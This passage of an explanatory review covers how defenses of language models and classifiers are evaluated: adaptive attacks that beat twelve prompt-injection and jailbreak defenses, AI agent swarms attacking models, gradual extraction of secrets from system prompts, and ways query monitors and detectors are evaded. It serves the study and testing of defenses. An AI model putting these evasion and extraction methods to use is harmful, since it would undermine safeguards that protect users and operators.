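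That example comes from *The Attacker Moves Second* by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), who found that evaluations of language-model defenses usually relied on one or both of these easy tests. They consider this worse than the practice in image classification a decade earlier. They recommend using both searches tuned to each defense and human testers.

The argument for using human testers applies only to language models. In 2025, skilled people regularly found jailbreaks that the algorithms had missed, whereas a simple algorithm finds adversarial images far more reliably than any person could.

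### Twelve defenses attacked again

Nasr and colleagues, of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, ETH Zürich and elsewhere, released their study in October 2025 and later presented it at USENIX Security 2026. For each of 12 published defenses, they chose the attacks they thought most likely to beat it.

They defined three levels of access: white-box, black-box with the scores the model gives to each possible output, and black-box with only the final text.

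All their attacks repeat the same cycle of proposing candidates, scoring them, keeping the best and using those to propose more. They ran this cycle in four ways:

- The gradient attack used the model's internals to choose which tokens to change. The researchers consider such attacks unreliable for text and used this one against a single defense.
- In the reinforcement learning attack, a language model proposed an attack, saw the response and its score, and tried again. It had five attempts per session and 32 sessions per target, and training adjusted its parameters to favor what worked.
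- In the search attack, a language model rewrote the most promising earlier attempts, using scores and comments from a second model.
- The human attack was an online competition with more than 500 participants, $20,000 in prizes and 40 challenges. Participants could watch the agent's reasoning and actions as it processed their text.

The table gives the results of the automated attacks.

| Defense | How it works | Attack success rate |
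|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks trusted text and tells the model to attend to it | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds a prompt optimized to prevent harmful answers | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on prompt injections | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on prompt injections, for use in agents | 96% |
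| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Screen text with a separate detector | Above 90% each |
| PIGuard | Screens text with a separate detector | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Tests whether an input distracts a model from a secret task | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Runs the agent a second time without the user's request | 76%, or 95% with knowledge of the defense |

Designers of most of these defenses had reported near-zero attack success rates. AgentDojo's static attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% against MetaSecAlign. The researchers checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure they hadn't merely exploited the scoring.

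The human participants beat every challenge. On a subset of scenarios, the search attack succeeded 69% of the time and the participants collectively succeeded 100% of the time. This result compares one program with the best efforts of hundreds of people, so it doesn't show that a typical human tester would have succeeded more often than the program.

The table does not rank the defenses. Nasr and colleagues followed each defense's original test procedure, so the tasks varied, and they also varied the attacks. They warn that the figures are "not necessarily comparable across defenses". PIGuard's 71% could reflect a better defense or a less suitable attack. The researchers also see some practical value in detectors, which are easy to add and can stop unsophisticated attackers.

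### What secrecy was worth

Two of the 12 defenses depend on information hidden from the attacker. MELON runs an agent twice, first normally and then with the user's request replaced by a hidden request to summarize the material the agent has read. If the agent takes the same action in both runs, the user's request can't have caused it, so MELON flags the material as containing an injection.

Without knowledge of this scheme, the search attack succeeded 76% of the time on one open-weight model, Llama-3.3-70B. It happened to find injections that took effect only in the normal run. When Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker MELON's paper and code, the search quickly learned to produce such injections deliberately, and its success rate rose to 95%.

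In this test, secrecy raised the share of attacks MELON stopped from 5% to 24%, but persistence alone still defeated it about three times out of four. Rewording the hidden request would have been easy but would not have helped much, because the informed attack exploited the existence and purpose of the second run, which are part of MELON's design.

Data Sentinel's secret is much more like a cryptographic key. The defense asks a model to repeat a secret string while ignoring the input, and flags the input as an attack if the model fails. A defender can easily change the string, and an attacker who never sees the detector's output has no obvious way to extract it. Nasr and colleagues got past the defense anyway, using inputs that subtly redefined the user's task but still let the model repeat the string. A secret can therefore meet Carlini and colleagues' two conditions for legitimacy and still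 give no protection against an attack that works without knowing it.

### Longer tests and better attackers

Defenses that look strong in a short test can fail in a longer one. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) placed three secrets in a chatbot's instructions and built an AI attacker to extract them. The attacker made ten attempts per round, saw the replies, and refined whatever had worked best. The researchers scored each leak from 0 to 1 and treated 0.9 as critical.

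After 25 rounds, or 250 attempts, a sandwich defense that put security rules at both ends of the instructions had leaked only 0.4% of the time, with a worst score of 0.05. At round 277 a reply scored 0.95. The other defenses that worked through the chatbot's instructions also reached the critical level:

- plain rules against revealing credentials, at round 49;
- tags marking the user's text as data, at round 84;
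- a statement that the developer's instructions outrank the user's, at round 247.

Another run might give a different order, since chance affects when the attacker finds something that works. But in every case, scores stayed near zero for a long time and then jumped in a single round. An evaluator who stopped before the jump would have seen no sign of how close the defense was to failing.

An output filter, which blocks replies containing pieces of the hidden instructions, had no recorded leaks in three runs totaling 15,000 attempts. This result is less impressive than it looks because the filter and the scoring program both searched for exact matches. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that a reply containing an encoded secret could have passed the filter without counting as a leak. Several of them work for Swept AI, which sells this kind of testing.

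An attacker's skill matters as much as its persistence. By late 2026, the best models resisted nearly all the attacks in static benchmarks and in some tests based on human attacks. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that attacks from a large public competition succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. But people had written those attacks against other models, so they were effectively a static test of the newer ones.

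Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind built an attacker from 16 AI agents that shared notes and could make a total of 320 attempts on each of 100 scenarios. They then varied the model that powered the attacking agents while keeping the defender, Gemini 4 Argon, the same. When the attacker used any of three smaller Gemini models and was limited to 150 attempts, the defender resisted in 100% of scenarios. When the attacker also used Gemini 4 Argon, the defender resisted in 87%, and this fell to 66% when the attacker could make all 320 attempts. Three open-weight models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, resisted the strongest attacker in 1% of scenarios.

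Attackers also did better when they could draw on past successes or read the defender's reasoning. When Gemini 4 Argon attacked the smaller Gemini 3.8 Flash without any stored strategies, the defender resisted in 35% of scenarios. When the attacker could save successful strategies and reuse them in later scenarios, resistance fell to 5%. In a separate test, Gemini 4 Argon's resistance to a weaker attacker fell from 100% to 92% when the attacker could read Gemini 4 Argon's reasoning.

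The researchers turned off the safeguards outside the models, so these rates don't describe Google's products. The attacker's goals were also mostly harmless actions unrelated to the user's task, which a model might resist less than obviously dangerous ones. Even so, a developer who had tested Gemini 4 Argon with only the three weaker attackers could have reported perfect resistance to adaptive attacks.

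Other evaluators can't easily repeat such tests. Kurakin and colleagues say most researchers do not release their adaptive attackers, out of legitimate concern about misuse. The one reproducible open-source attacker they found succeeded in only 2 of 80 scenarios against Gemini 3.6 Flash with its external safeguards on. A version of their own attacker succeeded in 6 of the same 80 within 25 attempts.

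### Defenses enforced outside the model

In some newer defenses, a separate program checks each action an agent tries to take and blocks any that its rules forbid, whatever the agent has read. These defenses don't rely on a model recognizing an attack. Their designers have reported excellent results, but mostly on static benchmarks. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) warn in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that static benchmarks also made the earlier defenses look strong.

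Their protocol, published in June 2026, assumes the attacker knows the rules. It calls for attacks that optimize text against the checking program, disguise where data came from, trick the user into approving a harmful action, or look for information leaking through side channels such as error messages. Besides attack success, evaluators should report how many ordinary tasks the agent still completes, how often it asks the user for approval, and how much extra computation the defense needs.

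In the first run, Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, a defense that restricts which tools an agent may use and how. The agent used a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B, on AgentDojo tasks in banking, Slack messaging and office work. Their adaptive attack targeted the language model that Progent uses to update its rules.

| | No defense, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
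|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office work | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average success | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| User tasks completed | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

Progent clearly helped against the standard attack. The adaptive result is much weaker evidence, because an attacker who knows the defense can still use the standard attack and so should succeed at least 4.2% of the time. Taking the more successful attack in each area gives an average success rate of about 4.8%. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that disguising the harmful action as routine also made the agent less likely to carry it out.

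No attack succeeded on the office tasks even without Progent, so those tasks can't be used to judge how well it stops attacks. With the defense in place, the agent also completed far fewer tasks and needed about 15 times as many calls to a language model. Narisetty and colleagues work for LaunchSafe, which is building its own security tools on this approach, but they say only that the result is consistent with such defenses being harder to beat, and that it does not establish this. They tried one handwritten attack on one weak model.

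### Whether to limit the attacker's budget

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers a large amount of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defense worked, not how much computation it took to break. Carlini and colleagues ask evaluators to assume an "infinitely thorough" adversary who takes as long as needed to find the best attack. Nasr and colleagues accept that a defense, like a cipher, can be secure because breaking it takes too much computation, but only if the amount required is beyond current technology. A defense that a cluster of GPUs can break in 24 hours does not meet that standard.

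Others think raising the attacker's costs is a worthwhile goal in itself. Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) examined machine-learning systems with millions of users. In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, they argue that perfect security is usually impossible, so defenders should try to make an attack cost more than it is worth. Computer security researchers call this cost the work factor. The paper reports that attackers seldom succeeded on the first attempt, even with complete knowledge of the system, and suggests cutting off users who submit several suspicious inputs.

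*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) applies this argument to jailbreaks and responds directly to Nasr and colleagues. In its example, one model complies with a harmful request immediately and another refuses nine times before complying on the tenth attempt. An evaluation that allows ten attempts gives both a 100% attack success rate, although the second took ten times as much effort. Ehghaghi and colleagues therefore report how many arithmetic operations an attack needs, on average, before half the harmful requests have succeeded.

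Their results also show a weakness in this approach. Moving from the smallest Qwen2.5 model they tested to the largest raised the compute needed for a gradient attack about 20-fold, from 20 trillion to 400 trillion operations. The compute needed for an attack that rewrites requests with stock templates rose less than threefold, from 8 trillion to 23 trillion operations. A sensible attacker would use the templates, so attacking the largest model takes at most 23 trillion operations, however many the gradient attack needs.

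These attacks also used very little compute. Even the gradient attack took only 3 to 10 hours on one GPU for 200 requests, or about one to three minutes per request. Ehghaghi and colleagues record an attack's cost as infinite if it did not reach 50% success within ten steps, which means only that they stopped the attack before it reached that rate. Researchers ordinarily run the gradient attack for 500 steps.

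Other measures of attacker effort are easier to interpret. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates how many dollars an attacker would spend to find a jailbreak that works across many requests. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) predicts how many attempts an attacker needs to reach a chosen success rate. It fits a curve to results from a smaller test, because success on the first attempt is a poor guide to success after many.

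Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5, which Narisetty and colleagues cite, show how much an attacker's success rate depends on the number of attempts. An adaptive attacker succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had the same independent 4.7% chance, at least one of a hundred would succeed more than 99% of the time. The measured rate was far lower, so some targets must have been much harder than others.

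A measured attack cost can overstate the security of the system tested but not understate it, because someone else may find a cheaper attack than the evaluators did. A measured attack success rate has the same bias. A measured cost can also go out of date. Gemini 4 Argon's resistance fell from 100% to 87% at the same limit of 150 attempts only because a better model was attacking it.

The two sides are partly talking about different resources, queries and computation. A company can limit how many times somebody queries its product, and a robustness claim can reasonably include that limit if the company enforces it. But it can't limit how much computation an attacker does elsewhere. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues found that pop-ups optimized against one web agent also worked on others without further changes, so an attacker can do much of the work where the company never sees it. For computation,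 Nasr and colleagues' position is safer unless an attack needs far more than any plausible attacker could obtain.

### Information the defense would not have

Evaluators can also make a defense look stronger by giving it information it wouldn't have in real use. Zhang, Guan and colleagues raised this problem in *0%, 45%, or 99%* (August 2026). They studied systems in which a separate model, called a guard, screens requests before they reach a chatbot. Either the guard or the chatbot can refuse a harmful request, but papers usually report only the combined result and credit it to the guard.

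The researchers disguised harmful requests, for instance by rewriting them as computer code, and counted the guard's refusals separately from the chatbots'. They kept the guard, the chatbots and the requests the same and changed only what the guard could read.

| What the guard read | Blocked by the guard, per 100 requests | Refused by the chatbot | Guard's share of refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placeholder text, with the request inside an image | 0 | All refusals | 0% |
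| The disguised request, as the attacker sent it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The original request, before the disguise | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

The first two situations can occur in real use, and the attacker can choose between them. The third situation can't occur, because a guard with the original request would already have defeated the disguise. Giving the guard that request cut attack success from 25–48% to 1%, but an ordinary results table would describe all three tests in the same way.

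The same error inflated results for ECSO, a defense in which the chatbot checks its own answer and may write a new one. In the most extreme case, ECSO appeared to reduce attack success by 63 percentage points. When it received only what the attacker had sent, the reduction was 3 points, which was not statistically significant. The original request mattered mainly when the chatbot wrote its new answer, although the researchers had predicted that it was helping ECSO detect harm. At that step, the chatbot was responding to the plain request, which no attacker had sent, instead of the disguised one.

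Some defenses benefited, but one that paraphrases the input several times and takes a majority vote did equally well with and without the extra information.

This mistake is easy to make because ECSO's reference code has only one field for the prompt, so it can't separate what the attacker sent from the request behind it. The researchers found similar risks in other published testing code, but no other published result that the error had inflated. Their exact figures come from a few models and disguises and may not apply elsewhere. Evaluators can avoid the error by storing the attacker's prompt and the underlying request separately and recording which one each part of the defense reads.

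## What the attacker may change and what it is trying to achieve

A threat model also has to limit what the attacker can change and specify the attacker's goal. If either choice is unrealistic, even a thorough search by a fully informed attacker provides only weak evidence about the attacks a system will face in use.

### Norms and budgets

Image researchers usually give the attacker an ordinary photograph and a perturbation budget. They measure the size of a change with an ℓp norm, a formula that combines the changes to all the pixel values into one number. If those changes are δ₁, δ₂ and so on, the norms that appear most often are:

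- ℓ∞, the largest single change, max |δᵢ|;
- ℓ2, the straight-line distance, √(δ₁² + δ₂² + …);
- ℓ0, the number of values that changed at all, by any amount.

A common ℓ∞ budget is 8/255, the 8-step limit in the CIFAR-10 tests described earlier. The attacker can change all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 photograph at once, but each by at most about 3% of the range, so a value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128. With an ℓ0 budget of 1, the attacker can change only one value, but by any amount, even from 0 to 255.

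These limits made robustness easy to compute. An attack program can enforce an ℓ∞ budget with simple arithmetic. If the budget is 8 and a step raises a pixel's value from 120 to 131, the program resets it to 128. Such small changes almost never alter what the photograph shows, so the original label remains correct and a program can count the errors without anyone looking at the pictures.

*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) reports a typical pair of results for the same kind of network, trained in two ways on CIFAR-10 and attacked with projected gradient descent at a budget of 8/255. With ordinary training, accuracy fell from 93% on unaltered images to 2% under attack. With adversarial training, it fell from 83% to 52%. Adversarial training therefore raised accuracy under attack by about 49 points and lowered accuracy on unaltered images by about 10.

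### Looking for an attacker who obeys the rules

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, counted well over fifty recent papers that used these rules, many of which cited security as their reason. They then looked for a real product or service whose attackers would need their changes to be invisible, and could not find a convincing one. Their examples of more plausible attackers work under other constraints:

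| What the attacker must do | Example |
|---|---|
| Make a change nobody could notice | None found |
| Preserve the content of a particular item | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Avoid looking or sounding suspicious | Hiding a command to a voice assistant in a television advertisement |
| Deliver some kind of payload | Sending spam or malware |
| Nothing in particular | Unlocking a stolen phone that recognizes its owner's face |

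People who stream a boxing match illegally can crop the picture or film a television screen, because their viewers will tolerate the worse picture. Some attackers benefit from subtle changes, but if an invisible change doesn't work, they can try a visible one.

Papers often used the example of an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign so that a self-driving car misreads it. Gilmer and colleagues point out that the attacker could instead knock the sign over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and always works. The car's designers have to plan for missing signs in any case.

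The norms are also a poor measure of what people notice. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel is barely visible, but it usually changes many pixel values by a large amount.

To show how much it matters what the attacker may change, Gilmer and colleagues tested the best available defense for MNIST's handwritten digits, which nobody had broken within its ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they let the attacker change the background freely but leave the digit intact, accuracy fell to zero. They also drew a line across the image at a random angle, which required no knowledge of the model. It took a median of six attempts to make the classifier err.

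### When a defense is worth its cost

A defense against small changes to an image can help an attacker who is free to choose the image. Such an attacker can submit ordinary photographs until the classifier gets one wrong. Many of the defenses that Gilmer and colleagues reviewed made this easier by increasing the error rate on ordinary photographs.

Whether such a defense improves accuracy overall depends on how common attacks are. Let p be the share of inputs that come from attackers. The defense helps if

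p × (accuracy gained under attack) > (1 − p) × (accuracy lost on ordinary inputs).

Gilmer and colleagues report that adversarial logit pairing, a variant of adversarial training, beats an undefended model only if attackers are present at least 7.1% of the time and use the attack in the test, a ten-step search within an ℓ∞ budget. The figures from Eykholt and colleagues give a break-even point of about 17.5% for their network.

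This calculation treats all errors as equally harmful. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris) gives the example of a bank that wrongly approves a loan. An ordinary borrower may return the money or a court may recover it, but a fraudster may already have moved it abroad. If an error under attack does ten times as much harm as an ordinary one, the break-even point for Eykholt and colleagues' network drops to about 2%.

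Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of Gilmer and colleagues' paper, disagreed with part of its argument. He thought that for security the number of errors mattered less than whether an attacker could find them easily, repeat them reliably and reuse them against other models. Small changes to an undefended network's inputs produce errors of this kind. He also thought it too optimistic to assume that attackers are never present and too pessimistic to assume that they always are.

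Carlini and colleagues' argument for testing small changes still holds when a defense fails the test. An attacker who may repaint the whole background may also change each pixel slightly, so, other things being equal, the less restricted attacker can do at least as well. The argument gives no reason to trust a defense that passes, as the MNIST defense showed when its accuracy fell to zero. It also assumes that the realistic attacker can find the small changes, which usually requires a copy of the model or many queries.

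### Files that must still work

Malware authors are real attackers, and the programs they alter must still run and do their damage. That constraint has little to do with the distance between the original and altered programs. A detector typically converts a program into a long list of features, and at least two papers defended such detectors against attackers who could change only a few features. Gilmer and colleagues find it implausible that a malware author would accept this limit. Such an author can encrypt the harmful part, rewrite the code around it or start again, and may change many features without affecting what the program does. Conversely, even a single feature might be impossible to change without breaking the program.

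A realistic test therefore has to alter actual programs and check that they still work, which takes much more work than resetting a pixel value to 128. The defense may also need to be different. A detector can rely on features that are hard for the attacker to change, even if it remains easy to fool in theory.

Raff and colleagues describe an attack on the antivirus product Cylance in which the changes to a file did not have to be small. The product used a list of trusted material to avoid false alarms. Researchers worked out what was on the list and added strings from it to malicious files, which the detector then rated as harmless. The files still worked because the added strings did not interfere with the code.

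### No bounds and no fixed goal

Tests of chatbots usually put no limit on the input. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that this makes it unclear which inputs should count as attacks. For example, a user could paste in a harmful passage and ask the model to repeat it. The output would be harmful, but the user would learn nothing new. Researchers could limit the attacker to a prefix of fixed length, and some have required the text to be fluent, but no such rule has become standard as the 8/255 limit did for images.

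The attacker's goal is just as hard to define. A wrong label is easy to recognize, but "harmful output" has no formal definition. Rando and colleagues note that even people have trouble judging it, since a non-expert can't easily tell whether bomb instructions would work. Models used as judges also make errors.

Schwinn and colleagues add that a single score can mix robustness with differences in what developers intended their models to refuse. Some benchmarks count reproducing copyrighted text as a failure, but not every developer trains its model to refuse such requests. If half the requests in a benchmark concern copyright, a model that reproduces copyrighted text freely but resists every other attack would have an attack success rate of 50%, and a model that never reproduces copyrighted text but gives bomb instructions to anyone who asks could get the same score.

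The success of a prompt injection attack is less ambiguous. If the attacker wants an AI agent to send an email to a stranger, a program can check whether the agent sent it. The input is still unbounded, and the test needs a realistic set of tools and tasks, which takes a lot of work to build.

Some threat models for language models also let the attacker change the model itself. The attacker can train an open-weight model further, or remove some of its parameters, until it stops refusing requests. This would be pointless as a test of an image classifier, because the attacker could train it to give wrong labels. With a language model, the attacker wants information the model has but withholds, and may not care if the model gets worse at everything else.

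Researchers have tried to build models that resist such retraining, but success is hard to define. An attacker can always edit the parameters of a downloaded model, so a defense has to be judged by whether the edited model is useful to them. Evaluators also have far more to search. Rando and colleagues say that a model often has 1,000 times as many parameters to adjust as an input has values. A developer who tests an open-weight model only with prompts has not tested it against parameter editing, which is available to everyone who downloads the model.

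### Narrower problems or messier ones

Rando and colleagues see two good reasons to study attacks: to expose real vulnerabilities and to understand why models fail. They want each paper to make clear which one it is pursuing. Showing that a widely used chatbot can help with a serious crime is valuable even without a precise definition of harm. To advance scientific understanding, researchers should choose a narrow, formally defined problem, as image researchers did with ℓp norms. If researchers can't solve such problems, Rando and colleagues see little hope for the broader ones.

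Schwinn and colleagues also argue for narrower problems and suggest some examples. A benchmark could test only whether an attacker can get a model to use slurs after its developer has told it not to. A program can check this by comparing the model's output with a list of words. Researchers could test for each kind of harm separately instead of combining toxicity, unfairness and copyright violations in one score. To compare attack algorithms, they could measure how much each one raises the probability that the model begins its answer by agreeing to help. That measure requires no judge, although a model can agree to help and then say nothing useful.

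There is also a case for studying the messy problems directly, since they are closer to what real attackers do. Schwinn and colleagues give examples of weaknesses that simplified tests missed. Image classifiers that withstood ℓp attacks still failed when researchers changed the colors or the weather in a scene. People found they could jailbreak most leading language models of the time by phrasing a harmful request in the past tense, which automated attacks had not revealed. Simplified problems may also go out of date quickly as models improve.

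Rando and colleagues argue that a developer can't prevent jailbreaks just by blocking one kind of answer, because an attacker can split a harmful request into questions that each look innocent. They are responding to the view that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than image attacks, since a chatbot should never explain how to build a bomb, whereas an image classifier must still output "guacamole" for pictures of guacamole.

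The history of ℓp norms gives some support to both sides. Clear rules let researchers discover that many defenses did not work, which would have been much harder with a vague goal. But Gilmer and colleagues report that the best solutions essentially optimized directly for the chosen norm and did not seem to carry over to other kinds of change. Likewise, a model that never uses slurs might be no better at withholding bomb instructions. Narrow tests are therefore most useful for finding out whether an attack or defense works at all, but a developer needs a broader test before making a claim about a product.

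In February 2025, Schwinn and colleagues thought that outsiders were unlikely to break large numbers of language-model defenses, as they had with more than 50 image defenses, because the work would cost too much. Nasr and colleagues published successful attacks on 12 defenses that October, which counts against the prediction. However, their team included researchers from three leading AI companies, so cost may still deter most academics.

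### What real attackers do

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues looked for evidence of how people attack machine-learning systems outside the laboratory. Several of the researchers worked in industry, including at Meta and Norton. They first searched a public database of more than 1,600 reports of AI failures, where "evasion" returned two results and "adversarial machine learning" returned six.

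They then studied a commercial system that detects phishing pages, which imitate a company's website to steal passwords. In July 2022 the system analyzed hundreds of thousands of pages and referred 9,174 that it could not classify with confidence to human analysts. Two of the researchers reviewed these pages and stopped after about half, when they had found 100 that might be adversarial examples.

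The tricks on those pages were simple, and some pages used more than one. The attacker had changed the style of the company's name on 25 pages, blurred the logo on 23, cropped images on 20 and left out the company's name on 16. Some pages misspelled words such as "password". Phishers had been using tricks like these for decades to stop programs from reading text in images.

Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out that some attackers used gradients, since only the attackers know how they made the pages. The sample also contains only pages that made the detector unsure, so it excludes any page that fooled the detector completely. The study is good evidence that simple tricks are common and often effective, but weaker evidence that sophisticated ones are rare.

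Their third case was a contest in 2021 in which participants altered ten phishing pages to get them past seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. Four teams beat every detector on every page. The organizers ranked them by how many queries they had made:

| Place | Queries | What is known about the work |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 320 | Two experts, who finished on day 42 |
| 2nd | 343 | |
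| 3rd | 608 | One person, who finished on day 12 |
| 4th | 9,982 | Probably automated, with little human effort |

The winners' attack used the fewest queries, but they relied on extensive knowledge of how web pages work and took much longer than the person in third place, although they spent part of that time waiting to see how their rivals did. A criminal might well prefer the fourth team's approach, and an evaluator who measures effort only in queries would miss this.

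Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that threat models should include the costs and benefits to both the attacker and the defender. They cite Konstantin Berlin, then head of AI at the security company Sophos, who said that the expensive part of an attack was building a tool to produce many varied attacks with no obvious features in common. An attacker whose cheap methods already work has little reason to pay for better ones.

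This evidence is from 2021 and 2022, and the argument depends on sophisticated attacks being expensive. The AI agents that Kurakin and colleagues tested in 2026 developed prompt injections on their own and shared what they learned. If such tools become cheap and easy to get, attackers won't need expertise to use methods that once appeared only in research papers.

### Protection outside the model

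A real attacker has to get past a whole system, and the model may be a small part of it. Apruzzese and colleagues describe the four layers that Facebook used against spam. The first looked for signs of automation, such as a script sending many requests. The second checked for fake or stolen accounts, and the third looked for behavior unlike that of normal users. Only the fourth examined the content of a post, using the kind of classifier that research papers usually attack. Spammers who could fool that classifier every time would still fail if an earlier layer caught them.

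Raff and colleagues argue that most companies should consider protections like these before paying for a robust model. They calculate that if a normal model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks that always succeed, a robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate to be worthwhile. It can therefore lose at most 0.95 percentage points of accuracy, and less once the extra cost of training is counted. The adversarially trained network in Eykholt and colleagues' test lost ten percentage points.

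Raff and colleagues apply the argument to eight published cases. In one, criminals in China used stolen photographs and deepfakes to get past a face-recognition system and issue fraudulent tax invoices worth $77 million. Raff and colleagues argue that requiring people to register in person and receive a cryptographic key would have protected the system better than a more robust face recognizer. In another case, a printed sticker worn on a hat stopped a system from recognizing the wearer's face. Outside the laboratory, a strange sticker on someone's forehead would probably attract a guard's attention. These are the researchers' judgments about what would have worked, and they did not test them.

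Eykholt and colleagues did test one measure outside the model. Attackers usually send a model many nearly identical images while looking for one that fools it, so they added a monitor that compared each query with the previous 50. Projected gradient descent eventually fooled their adversarially trained network in all 100 trials without the monitor, but succeeded only 7 times before being caught when the monitor was on. The 100% success rate is surprisingly high for a network that was 52% accurate under the same attack and budget, and the changes to the images may have built up beyond the budget over repeated rounds.

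The monitor was also easy to evade. When the attacker sent enough harmless images between the suspicious ones, the attack's success rate returned to almost 100%. An attacker could also spread the queries over several accounts. An attacker with a copy of the model, or a similar model, can do the whole search elsewhere and submit only the finished image. Eykholt and colleagues accept that the model itself must be robust against an attacker who already has a working attack. They value monitoring because it slows other attackers down and gives the defender time to respond.

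A filter can check a language model's answer before the user sees it. Image classifiers did not allow this protection because their output is only a label, which gives a filter little to inspect. Schwinn and colleagues cite strong results for filters on inputs and outputs, although Nasr and colleagues later got past four detectors that screen text.

Raff and colleagues still recommend robust models for governments, banks and companies whose models become part of other firms' products. They also see few alternatives to robust models in cases like Cylance's, where anyone can obtain the product and study it at leisure. Other companies should plan for robustness in the long run, because as they block easier methods of attack, the model will eventually become the easiest remaining target.

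## How success is counted

Two evaluators can run the same attack on the same model, collect the same answers and still report very different success rates. One may count attempts while the other counts tasks, or allow a hundred tries while the other allows one. They may also disagree about which answers are harmful.

### What the common measures count

Researchers mostly report an image classifier's robust accuracy at a fixed perturbation budget. Some instead report the smallest successful perturbation, the smallest change to each image that makes the model get it wrong. Suppose these changes are 2, 5, 9 and 20 steps on the 0–255 scale for four photographs. Robust accuracy is then 75% at a budget of 4, 50% at 8 and 25% at 10. The 50% figure alone doesn't show that a third photograph would fail if the budget rose by one step. In practice, an attack finds a change that works, but a better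 attack may find a smaller one.

For language models, "attack success rate" can mean at least three things:

- the share of all attempts that succeed;
- the share of tasks that succeed when the attacker gets one attempt at each;
- the share of tasks in which at least one of K attempts succeeds.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the name "attack success rate" is misleading. It sounds like the share of attacks that succeed, but papers usually report the share of goals achieved, such as getting a chatbot to help with a phishing website.

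Suppose an attacker makes ten attempts at each of ten requests and succeeds ten times in total. The success rate per attempt is 10%. The success rate per request, which counts a request as a success if any of its ten attempts succeeds, is 10% if all the successes came on the same request and 100% if there was one success on each.

### Repeated attempts

If each attempt at an attack has an independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. An attack with a 2% chance per attempt therefore has a 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%, chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. A paper could report either 2% or 87% for the same attack on the same model.

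The calculation also assumes that every request has the same 2% chance of success on each attempt. If two requests in every hundred always work and the rest never do, the average success rate per attempt is still 2%, but the share of requests that work at least once in 100 attempts is also only 2%.

Chouldechova and colleagues found that this spread matters in practice. They tested two Llama 2 chat models at different temperatures, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. With one answer per request, the success rate stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures. When one success in 49 answers was enough, the rate rose with temperature. Higher temperatures made many requests less likely to succeed on any single attempt, but gave a small chance to others that had almost none. A request with a 5% chance per attempt has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 49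 attempts.

They also re-examined a published comparison between GCG, the gradient-based attack described earlier, and Generation Exploitation, which samples answers under many different settings. The reported success rates were 31% for GCG and 89% for Generation Exploitation. But Generation Exploitation drew 392 answers to each request and counted as a success if any one of them worked, while GCG got a single answer. An attack with a 1% chance per answer would succeed within 392 answers 98% of the time, so we can't tell from these figures which attack is better.

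An elaborate jailbreak should at least work better than repeating the unaltered request. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unaltered requests to the smaller Llama 2 model 50 times each at a high temperature, and 83% of the requests got at least one answer that counted as a success. The study that collected those requests tested 17 jailbreaks with about 50 attempts each. The best reached 88% on the same model, and most of the others stayed below 60%. The two groups used different judges, so the five-point gap is weak evidence that the best jailbreak works better than repetition.

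The number of attempts allowed can reverse the ranking of two attacks. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared two attacks on Vicuna, an open-weight model. DeepInception, which wraps a request in a science-fiction story, succeeded on 32% of 50 requests with one answer per request. An attack that keeps rephrasing the request succeeded on 64% with up to 25 answers per request. When both were allowed up to five answers, DeepInception succeeded on 66% and the rephrasing attack on 16%. The second test also cut the rephrasing attack's starting points from five to one, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal.

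### The arithmetic of judge error

A judge that makes mistakes changes the measured rate even if the attack and the number of attempts stay the same. Chouldechova and colleagues give the formula for one attempt per task:

measured rate = (share of real successes the judge catches) × (true rate) + (share of failures it wrongly flags) × (1 − true rate).

Suppose a judge catches 90% of real successes and wrongly counts 5% of failures as successes. A defense cuts the true success rate from 20% to 1%. The measured rate is 0.90 × 20% + 0.05 × 80% = 22% before the defense and 0.90 × 1% + 0.05 × 99% = 5.85% after it. The measured rate falls less than fourfold, although the true rate falls twentyfold, and most of the successes still counted are false alarms.

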